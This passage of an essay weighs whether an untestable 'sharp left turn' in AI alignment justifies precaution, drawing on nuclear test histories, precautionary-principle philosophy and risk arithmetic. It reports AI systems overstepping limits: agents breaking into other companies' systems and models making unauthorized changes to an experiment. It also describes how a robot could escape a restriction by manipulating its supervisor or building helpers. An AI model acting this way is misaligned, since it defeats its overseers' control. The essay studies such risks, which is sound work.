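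Critics have found three relevant differences between humans and AI: evolution discarded what individuals learned, it could act only through genes, and nobody supervised the result. Physicists assessing the LHC's safety answered each objection of this kind with a star that made a better comparison. Byrnes could answer only with an invented story. It can help people notice a way for things to go wrong, but it can't show how often they do, because it isn't a sample of real cases.

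### Calculating the worst case

In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, prepared to explode one in the New Mexico desert in a test called Trinity. Some of its scientists had worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more energy that could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere.

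The physicists compared how fast fusing nuclei would add energy to the hot air with how fast fast-moving electrons would remove it by giving off radiation. The reaction could spread only if the air gained energy faster than it lost it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed the highest rate that seemed theoretically possible. They also assumed that every reaction was the kind that releases the most energy.

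Even with these assumptions, the reaction lost more energy than it produced. At 3 million electronvolts, more than 100 times the temperature expected inside the bomb, it fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. The margin shrank at still higher temperatures, but to heat enough air that far, a bomb would have had to burn more than 1,000 metric tons of nuclear material completely.

The surviving detailed calculation dates from 1946, so it may not match the reasoning of 1945 exactly. The physicists thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The physicist Edward Teller had written in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test than it would be for later weapons, because the conclusions at the time of the test depended on longer extrapolations from known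 facts.

In 1946, before an underwater bomb test in the Pacific, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman worried that the bomb might start fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics, but thought nobody had enough imagination to foresee what would happen far into new territory. His reasoning resembles the unsampled-mechanism objection.

In 1979 two scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California answered him with a better theory. They calculated that a nuclear explosion could not spread through the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. They also calculated that an ocean could sustain such an explosion only if it had about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the Earth's oceans do, and if the bomb that ignited it released the energy of 20 million megatons of TNT.

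The Trinity physicists only had to show that energy losses in the air would exceed the gains, so they did not need to predict exactly what the air would do. They could set an upper limit on the gains because a nucleus has a known size, which limits how often nuclei can react.

An equivalent calculation for AI might compare how fast an AI's goals drift as it learns with how fast its supervisors correct them. If correction were faster even under the worst assumptions, the goals would stay close to what people wanted. But nobody knows how to measure the drift or what its upper limit is, so nobody can calculate the worst case.

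### The reaction that the model left out

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, Los Alamos scientists exploded a new type of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, they had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

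The designers misjudged the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, fuses readily with deuterium. Most of the remaining lithium was lithium-7, which they expected to add little. But as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains, neutrons turned the lithium-7 into tritium and helium as well.

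An earlier success had made the designers' methods look reliable. In November 1952 they exploded a larger device, Mike, whose fuel needed extreme cooling. They expected about 10 megatons and got 10.4. Instruments also detected surprisingly little fallout, which was partly why the planners of the 1954 test decided not to evacuate the nearby atolls.

This is a small example of what proponents fear. The methods had a good record with one fuel and failed with the next, and people were harmed because planners had trusted the record. This happened even though the designers knew the lithium-7 was there.

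Critics can also use this example. The reaction between lithium-7 and fast neutrons was an ordinary physical process, and scientists could have measured it without exploding a bomb, by firing neutrons at a piece of lithium. This component test would have been enough if they had known that lithium-7 needed testing.

The main difference from Trinity is how the physicists treated reactions they had not measured. For nitrogen they assumed the largest possible reaction rate, and for lithium-7 they assumed the effect was small. If they had also assumed the largest possible rate in 1954, they would have predicted a much wider range of explosion sizes and might have evacuated the islands. An AI laboratory could follow the same rule by listing everything its experiments treat as inactive, such as a notes file or a channel through which agents exchange messages, and then testing the effects of each.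 The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 would have belonged on that list.

### What an informative model needs

A theorist could try to study the danger in a model simple enough to analyze. In 2024, Kovarik and colleagues asked what such a model would have to contain. They considered a claim they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, that almost any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, known for observing that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

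They explain their method with a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure that it will reach the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. An accurate model of the flight might need mathematics that neither of them understands or that nobody has invented. Alice and Bob can check Bob's argument with a less accurate model, but it must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the flight time. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test his argument, however precise it is in other ways.

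Kovarik and colleagues then did the same for an argument that powerful AI would cause extinction.

| Part of the argument | What a model must include | A model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly | The things people care about are not basic parts of the model | One where the AI chooses between "help" and "harm" |
| A flawed goal gives an AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference hall full of fixed objects |
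| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game where the worst outcome is a crash |
| Restrictions will fail against a powerful AI | At least one way around them | A copy of the Earth built in Minecraft |

They illustrate the last part with a robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and order it to stay inside. The robot could persuade somebody to act for it, build a helper that hasn't been given the order, or rub out the chalk. It could also find a way to manipulate its supervisor that nobody had thought of. A model must allow at least one of these routes.

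For any argument, the modelers must also have tried to represent reality with at least some accuracy, so chess is no use for studying a war between medieval kingdoms. If they want a proof, an excellent team must also be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. Experts have done this for some forms of poker, but not for anything like the real world.

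Each condition makes a model more complicated, and none of the examples that Kovarik and colleagues built to illustrate the other conditions allows such a proof. They suspect that any model that meets all the conditions will be too complicated to analyze rigorously. Experiments could replace the proof, but they might require ever more powerful AI, which is the danger in question. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that AI-caused extinction might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

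The "might" matters because they did not prove that a simple enough model is impossible. The requirement for a nearly best strategy may also be stricter than necessary. The Trinity physicists never worked out in detail what burning air would do. Similarly, a proof that no AI of a certain kind could get past a certain restriction would not have to identify the AI's best strategy. But the physicists could calculate an upper limit on how fast nuclei react, while nobody knows a similar limit on the strategies available to an AI more capable than its designers.

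Kovarik and colleagues also leave open dividing the problem into parts and studying each in a manageable model. One part might be whether an AI keeps accepting correction as it gains knowledge, and another might be whether it can influence the people who correct it. This seems to me the most promising route they mention, but studying the parts separately could miss effects that depend on their interaction. In the 1954 explosion, lithium-7 added so much because the surrounding fusion supplied fast neutrons. Someone who studied each material separately, without those neutrons, would have missed the effect.

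### What would make a theory trustworthy?

Soares has said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Such a theory would be worth trusting about systems nobody has built only if it had first made correct predictions about existing systems, including in cases where people without the theory would have guessed wrong.

Changes of mechanism that have already happened would be a good test of a theory. Researchers could give a theorist only the results from before long reasoning and ask how that training would change each alignment score. Suppose the theory predicts that the model in the invented sweep, which failed to stop 2% of the time, will fail 6% of the time after training on long reasoning, 4% after long-running work with tools and 11% with a lasting memory. Suppose also that a good theory would get each number about right 80% of the time, and a worthless one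 10% of the time. Someone who had given the theory a 1% chance of being good would raise that to about 84% after three correct predictions.

That would be a remarkable record, but the bomb's designers were in a similar position after Mike. The next mechanism might contain something the theory overlooks, as the designers overlooked lithium-7's contribution to the yield. The theory would be more useful if it also identified the quantities its predictions depended on, such as how much an AI learns between corrections, because people could then check whether a new mechanism changed them.

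Theories of general intelligence can also be tested on people, the only generally intelligent beings we know. One commenter argued that since Ruthenis's fear of advanced AI was based on humans, the theory behind it must imply something testable about everyday human thinking. The commenter suggested scanning people's brains while they worked on very different problems. If people solve these problems with a single general method, the scans should look more alike than rival theories predict.

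Ruthenis thought that something like this might work but was unsure how to make it precise. Ruthenis's evidence was mostly about how thinking feels from the inside, such as how easily people find their way around unfamiliar places. It had not persuaded anyone who was not already sympathetic.

People use the same attention and memory for most difficult tasks, so a critic could expect a good deal of overlap in brain scans without believing in a single general method. Similar scans would therefore not settle much unless both sides committed to their predictions in advance.

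Another example in the same discussion was easier to check. Researchers have tested whether children who were born blind and later gained sight recognize by eye what they know by touch. Ruthenis predicted that they would not do so immediately but would learn very fast, from just a few examples. Another participant replied that the children learn faster than infants but still need days, with sleep in between. This exchange is closer to a real test than most of the debate, because the prediction was specific enough to be partly wrong.

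Ruthenis also described a result that would be significant evidence against the theory. While writing software, an AI would have to run into an unsolved mathematical problem by itself, recognize it, invent several layers of new concepts to solve it, and produce a working program. AIs would have to do this routinely in most fields, with little human help, while remaining as safe as language models. AI systems now prove open conjectures, so the first half of this is much nearer than it was in 2023. How often they do the rest without help is harder to tell.

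Two papers from 2026 go part of the way towards a predictive theory. Canale's scaling laws make falsifiable predictions, but these hold only while the mechanism stays the same.

Liu and colleagues came closer to the exam described above, because they predicted the side effects of alignment training before running it. Their best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation in the results, where a perfect method could have explained about 79%. That is well short of what the Trinity physicists had, and the study covers only one familiar kind of training. The obvious next experiment is to make the same predictions from a model trained without long reasoning and check them on a copy trained with it.

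## Can a worry that cannot be tested justify precaution?

Nobody has a theory or an experiment that can show in time whether a sharp left turn is coming, but governments and AI companies still have to decide what to build and how carefully. Environmental regulators have often been in a similar position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts how officials disregarded hazards such as asbestos because scientists had not proved that these hazards caused disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent the damage. Cases like this led to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before the evidence is conclusive.

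### Rio and Wingspread

Governments agreed on the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one reason for waiting but does not oblige them to take any particular measure.

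In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement. As quoted in SEHN's *Precautionary Principle*, it calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even if some causes and effects are not fully established. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity, and it requires the decision to be democratic and to consider all the alternatives, including no action.

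Under the Rio version, lack of proof that there will be a sharp left turn is a bad reason to reject an inexpensive AI safety measure. The Wingspread version is much more demanding, because developers would have to show that their system will not take such a turn. If the unsampled-mechanism objection is right, no experiment available today could show this, so a strict reading would stop development indefinitely. Defenders of the precautionary principle usually ask for proof to an agreed standard, not certainty. They also point out that requiring a company to show its product is safe gives it a reason to study the product, whereas it may prefer not to know about harm if it can sell until somebody else proves it.

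### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle based on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on which of two things happens. Someone following maximin would choose the first option, even if there were a 99% chance that the second would yield 15.

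Gardiner therefore applies maximin only under four conditions, adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls.

| Condition | Does the sharp left turn meet it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure | Probably, but Soares is confident that the turn is coming |
| The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that precaution guarantees | Doubtful, since many people hope for a great deal from advanced AI |
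| The options that precaution rules out have unacceptable possible outcomes | Yes, since one of them is human extinction |
| The threat is realistic | Disputed |

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where a homeowner avoids ruin by paying a premium they hardly miss. Advanced AI doesn't fit this pattern well, because giving it up might mean giving up cures for diseases that kill millions of people. Some defenders of Gardiner's rule take its second condition to mean that no gain can make up for extinction. But on that reading the precaution must guarantee survival, and a halt by one company or one country would not.

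Steel makes a more general criticism in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Gardiner's conditions describe an easy choice, in which a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires almost no sacrifice. Most decision rules recommend the precaution there, so the case doesn't show which rule to follow when precautions require large sacrifices or might not work. Most decisions about AI are of this harder kind.

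*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for concentrating on the worst outcome. One is that nobody can give the outcomes sharp probabilities, and the other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight however reliable the probabilities are. A proponent who is confident of the turn, as Soares is, can't use the first ground but can still defend caution on the second. If the turn is as likely as Soares thinks, he hardly needs the extra weight to justify caution.

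### Does precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Such a principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation carries possible risks too. A ban on a pesticide might reduce harvests, for example, so the principle forbids both the pesticide and the ban. Sunstein considers weaker versions, like the Rio Declaration's, trivial, because nobody demands complete certainty before acting.

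Defenders answer that hardly anyone holds the strong rule, since most versions apply only to severe dangers. They also doubt that the weak version is trivial, because opponents of regulation have often argued that a link between a product and a disease was not yet proved. People argue the same way about AI when they treat the lack of a demonstration as a reason to do nothing.

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) examines the weakness that Sunstein exploits. It is about nanotechnology, which some people feared would produce self-replicating machines and others hoped would cure most diseases. Hansson defines a mere possibility argument as one that goes directly from "this could happen" to "so we should do this" or "so we should not".

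Arguments that something bad could happen are sometimes good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a pistol and points it at his own head, "it could be loaded" is reason enough not to pull the trigger, even if nobody has evidence that it is. But people can invent an unlimited number of such arguments. Taking almost any action could lead to a social conflict that ends in war, and so could failing to take it.

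The pistol argument works because the visitor gains nothing by pulling the trigger. Hansson proposes two tests for other arguments. The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the feared outcome is just as possible without the action. If an argument fails either test, the possibility it raises gives no reason to choose one option over another.

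### A rival disaster

People who worry about delay can also argue from mere possibility. Perhaps a catastrophe is approaching that only advanced AI could prevent, or a pause would hand the lead to a much less careful developer. Nobody can test these claims in time either. The table gives invented values for each choice, from 0 for the end of humanity to 100 for the best future.

| | A turn would follow if AI went ahead | A delay would bring disaster | Neither |
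|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Delay | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The worst outcome is 0 either way, so maximin ranks the options equally, a small example of the paralysis Sunstein describes. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one in the same column and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Going ahead could fall short by up to 60 and delay by up to 100, so this rule favors going ahead. But somebody has to make up these scores, and if going ahead scored less than 60 in the middle column, because AI would only partly prevent the other disaster, the rule would favor delay.

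Hansson's tests help decide whether the middle column belongs in the table. "Some unknown mechanism might make AI turn on us" and "some unknown disaster might strike us without AI" are about equally empty, so they cancel each other out. To break the tie, each side has to give reasons. Soares gives a fairly specific account of how capability gains could break an AI's alignment. Someone who fears delay would have to name a disaster, explain why it would come during the delay, and show that AI would prevent it rather than help cause it.

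According to *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom argues that everyone alive today will die without it, so even a high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting if the goal is to give them as many healthy years as possible. Yudkowsky replied with a parable, *Asteroid of Immortality*, in which a cult uses Bostrom's reasoning to justify welcoming an asteroid.

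Bostrom's argument does better on the tests than an unnamed disaster would, because death from old age is certain, although whether AI would prevent it is speculative. But the two losses may not be equally bad. During a ten-year delay, people would die whom AI would have saved, while a sharp left turn could kill everyone and prevent all later generations. Someone who counts only people now alive will find the comparison much closer than someone who also counts people not yet born.

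The test of alternative causes weakens the case for one company stopping alone. If its competitors carry on, the turn may be almost as likely as before. The argument for stopping passes the test when it applies to all developers, because there would be no turn if nobody built a system capable of one.

### Steel's replies

Some defenders of precaution answer Sunstein by requiring a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies. Steel thinks this is not enough, because the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm may also meet that minimum. He would adjust the principle to each case by changing how much harm triggers it, how much evidence it needs, and what precaution it recommends. For example, one version would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another would replace the activity with an alternative, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that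 it will cause such harm.

Steel chooses among the versions by proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. He divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. His example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend a preemptive war there, the principle could not justify one.

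Suppose the sharp left turn would cause a permanent loss of human control over AI, and that the bare possibility of this harm is enough to justify precaution. A worldwide ban on AI research would then fail the consistency requirement, because enforcing it could possibly lead to a war between nuclear powers or to secret development by someone careless. A higher standard might require a detailed causal account with some evidence behind it. Proponents can argue that the sharp left turn meets this standard, citing human evolution and some models' behavior in tests. But the danger from a strictly enforced ban might meet it too, since governments have gone to war over smaller disputes.

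A milder precaution, such as requiring a test of each new mechanism in a small system first, is much less likely to cause a comparable catastrophe, so it can be consistent even at a low standard of evidence. Steel's method therefore makes drastic precautions harder to justify than modest ones, though it doesn't decide whether the worry is true. It also answers Sunstein's objection, because a precaution with its own dangers no longer follows automatically from the principle.

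### When the reassuring argument might be wrong

Critics often give the sharp left turn a low probability. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why a low estimate for a catastrophe usually needs correcting. Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but the argument could have a hidden flaw.

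They call the catastrophe *X* and the soundness of the argument *A*. The catastrophe can happen either in a world where the argument is sound or in one where it is not, so:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the report rather than a one-in-a-billion accident.

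For AI, let *A* be the soundness of an argument that the risk is small. A critic might argue that alignment has held up as models have grown, that powerful systems will be enlarged versions of present ones, and that the chance of catastrophe is therefore 0.001. The unsampled-mechanism objection is a reason to think this argument may be unsound. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of being sound, and that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 if it isn't:

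P(*X*) = 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009 + 0.01 = 0.0109

The total is about 0.011, eleven times the critic's figure, and 92% of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the critic had found the risk to be zero, the total would still be 0.01.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
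| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

A one-in-ten chance of a flaw is not a harsh estimate for a young field. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. A safety analysis for an earlier particle collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far greater than the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, researchers found a gap in its safety case and then repaired it.

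The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. Proponents who think that alignment fails by default would choose something near 0.5 or higher, while critics who expect people to notice and repair problems would choose 0.01. The formula doesn't settle this disagreement, but it shows that a critic who wants a very low total has to defend this estimate too, usually with a separate argument.

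Independent arguments can greatly reduce the risk from a flawed argument. If a second one reached the same conclusion, also with a 0.1 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.01, and the total would fall from 0.011 to 0.002. Physicists took this approach with the Large Hadron Collider, backing up the evidence from surviving stars with two other arguments, that tiny black holes would evaporate and that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge. Even so, Ord and colleagues thought in 2008 that the safety report should not be the last word. If the world would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, and there was one chance in 10,000 that the arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low.

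Ten good scaling sweeps all depend on the assumption that results carry over to a new mechanism, so they are not ten independent arguments. Evidence that people would notice misalignment and repair it in time would be more independent, because it could hold even if that assumption failed.

A flaw in an argument could also mean that the danger is smaller than estimated, but an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall, so doubt about the argument tends to raise it. Doubt lowers the estimates of people who are nearly certain of disaster. Suppose the argument from human evolution makes catastrophe 95% likely if it is sound, has a 40% chance of being flawed, and leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The total probability of catastrophe is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59.

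### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If the stakes are big enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost anything. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save an enormous number of lives in return. If you give the promise even one chance in a trillion and the stranger names a billion billion lives, the expected number of lives saved by handing over the wallet is a million. However small a probability you choose, the stranger can name a number large enough to outweigh it.

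Soares says the worry about AI does not depend on the same trick, though critics sometimes suspect it does. In a footnote to the post that introduced the sharp left turn, he writes that there is "a very large chance" of artificial general intelligence killing us, and he rejects the argument that the high stakes would justify working on the problem even if the probability were tiny. He would also call such an AI "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a low standard that somebody who thought like the mugger's victim would never accept.

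*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection in the same way. The title refers to the idea that the greater the possible disaster, the less evidence a warning needs before people should take it seriously. The paper applies this idea to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. They had no large statistical trials to rely on either. On this view, rough and contested probabilities are common in risk management, and people have to use them whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. The probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are also far from tiny.

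This is a good defense, but it makes the worry depend on the arguments for a high probability. If the comparison with human evolution fails and nothing replaces it, Soares can't fall back on the vast stakes, because he has given up that argument. People who put the chance at 1% are in between. They are not victims of a mugging, since homeowners routinely insure against fires with well under a 1% chance of happening in any year, but they can't justify every precaution that Soares could.

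Ord and colleagues also consider negligible risks, such as the chance that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but nobody can describe how it would, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so. The two possibilities cancel out, as in Hansson's tests. So a tiny probability matters only if there is some reason to connect it with one choice more than another. There is such a reason in the case of the sharp left turn, even for people who find the account behind it unlikely.

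### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that nobody should base policy on estimates of the probability of AI existential risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they look for a method a forecaster could use to convince a skeptic. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents involving similar drivers, but there is no comparable record for AI causing human extinction. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids using physics and data on thousands of small impacts, but nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. That leaves subjective judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

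Their main example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which AI experts and forecasters with excellent records spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them said at least 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

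A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Under one common way of scoring forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better, and under another about a trillion. This is a strong reason not to trust a claimed risk of 1% over one of 0.01%. It is a weaker reason to doubt a claim of 50%, which a 1% floor can't explain.

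They also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who call for restrictions must justify their estimates. This nearly reverses the Wingspread Statement, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve this disagreement, which is about who may impose risks or restrictions on whom.

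Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked whether good policies shouldn't be helpful on balance both if the risk is negligible and if it is high.

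The reader seems right about this. If the estimates are worthless, a low estimate is worthless too, and Gardiner's first condition, that the likelihoods are extremely insecure, is met. The argument weakens the case for an expensive policy that rests on a precise probability, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

Later writers have tried to replace the single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a die with only three of its six sides seen. One has a star and two are blank. One side in six is therefore known to have a star, and four in six could have one, counting the three unseen sides. Lohn calls the first figure Belief and the second Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

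The same probability can describe very different states of knowledge. Someone who gives a 25% chance of extinction might have solid evidence for 25% and against 75%. Someone else might have evidence for only 0.1% and against 0.3%, and know nothing about the remaining 99.6%. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against it.

Critics of the worry about an unsampled mechanism treat good sweeps as evidence against it, which lowers its Plausibility, while proponents think most of that evidence should count as ignorance. But any claim that nobody has studied has high Plausibility, so a costly precaution needs some Belief as well. Proponents have to find that Belief in evolution, the behavior of current models or theory.

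*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* reaches a conclusion like Narayanan and Kapoor's with a different argument. Another year without a disaster fits theories that predict doom about as well as it fits theories that predict safety, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. For asteroids, by contrast, routine observations of their orbits bring everyone's estimates together. A commenter objected that what we already know about algorithms, economics and politics provides plenty of relevant evidence. The writer answered that more data helps only if the rival theories predict different things, and suggested agreeing in advance on early signs that both sides would interpret the same way.

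The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* also recommends estimating things people can check, such as the conditions under which models behave deceptively. During the COVID pandemic, hospitalization rates were a checkable measure of this kind, while the ultimate figure was the share of infected people who died. This is good advice, but the strong form of the unsampled-mechanism objection rules out such early signs.

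### How much probability is enough?

No single probability justifies precaution in general, because the probability needed depends on what the precaution costs and how much it achieves. If a catastrophe would mean a loss *L*, and a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk, then the precaution is worth taking when the probability *p* is above:

*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

The table sets the loss at 1,000 units and uses invented costs. In the last row, the precaution also has a 2% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, which adds 20 to its expected cost.

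| Precaution | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Moderate | 20 | 25% | 8% |
| Drastic | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| Drastic, with its own danger | 120 | 50% | 24% |

The flat line in the invented sweep lowered someone's probability of a turn from 30% to about 4%, 18% or 29%, depending on whether they took it at face value, as weaker evidence than it looks, or as almost no evidence. If the turn is the catastrophe, a person at 4% should take only the minor precaution, a person at 18% should also take the moderate one, and a person at 29% should take all of them. So the unsampled-mechanism objection doesn't affect whether to take minor precautions, which even the corrected critic at 1.1% should accept, but it matters a lot for drastic ones.

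All of these thresholds fall as the loss grows. If the loss included every future generation, even a minute probability would justify the drastic precaution, and the problem of the mugger would return. The rival disaster limits this, because the same large loss would also apply to any chance that the precaution itself caused a catastrophe. In the last row, the precaution halves one danger but adds a 2% chance of another, so the probability needed could never fall below 4%, however large the loss.

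Untestability lowers these probabilities only modestly, since a real danger of this kind might give few early signs. With most risks, someone close to the threshold for taking precautions can wait for better evidence. But if no evidence can arrive before the point of no return, waiting achieves nothing, and someone who puts the probability at 18% has to decide based on that estimate.

A precaution against an untestable danger also has no natural end, because if no observation can change the 30%, it will still be 30% after twenty years. Suppose a complete halt costs 20 units a year and removes the whole risk while it lasts. It could save at most 30% of 1,000, or 300 units, so after 15 years its cost would equal the most it could save. If nobody had learned anything in the meantime, the danger would be as great as before. The economist Alan Randall argues that a remedy should both protect people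 and produce evidence, and that a remedy likely to produce more evidence should require weaker evidence of a threat. This favors precautions that help to make the worry testable. Proponents of a costly halt have to say what people would learn during it and what result would end it.

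## Which precautions fit a danger that may give no warning?

Most AI safety plans depend on a warning. Developers keep building, test each new model, and take expensive measures once a test shows something dangerous. Soares expects alignment scores to improve until the sharp left turn, so developers following such a plan might not act until after the point of no return.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three things that safe development needs. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable systems safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track how dangerous they are, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Many plans make restraint depend on evaluation. If the danger gives no warning, evaluation misses it, and under these plans nobody applies the restraint.

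### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to do something specific if a named condition comes true. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until experts have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same promise, because those who think the condition is far off don't expect to have to act on it soon.

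Anthropic adopted a simple precaution in November 2026. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer. A few weeks before adopting the precaution, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so such thresholds can be met in practice.

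A gain in ability triggers the wait, so the wait applies even to a model with perfect alignment scores. That suits a danger that gives no warning. But as Amodei worded the promise, the wait ends after 14 days even if nobody has learned anything.

### Three possible triggers

An if-then commitment can respond to bad behavior, to ability, or to a new source of ability.

| Trigger | What it assumes | Cost if the worry is false | What it misses if the worry is true |
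|---|---|---|---|
| Observed alignment failure | Misalignment becomes visible while people can still correct it | Low, since developers stop only after a real failure | A turn that follows a clean record |
| Capability threshold | Danger rises with an ability that people can measure | Moderate, since well-behaved models also have to wait | A jump past the threshold between two tests, or gains that the measure leaves out |
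| New mechanism | People recognize a new source of ability and can try it on a small scale | Possibly high, since developers change their methods all the time | Mechanisms that nobody recognizes, or danger from more of the same |

Companies already respond to observed failures. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI could respond because people noticed what the agents did and recognized it as wrong. A rule to pause after failures needs a minimum severity. All six Claude and GPT models that Lynch and colleagues tested made some unauthorized changes to an experiment, so a company that stopped after any failure could hardly ever continue.

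A model can reach a capability threshold without misbehaving, but people still have to decide what happens next. In his November plan, Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match. The obvious way to judge whether safety has improved is to run alignment tests, so the plan would rely on the same clean scores that the claim's proponents distrust.

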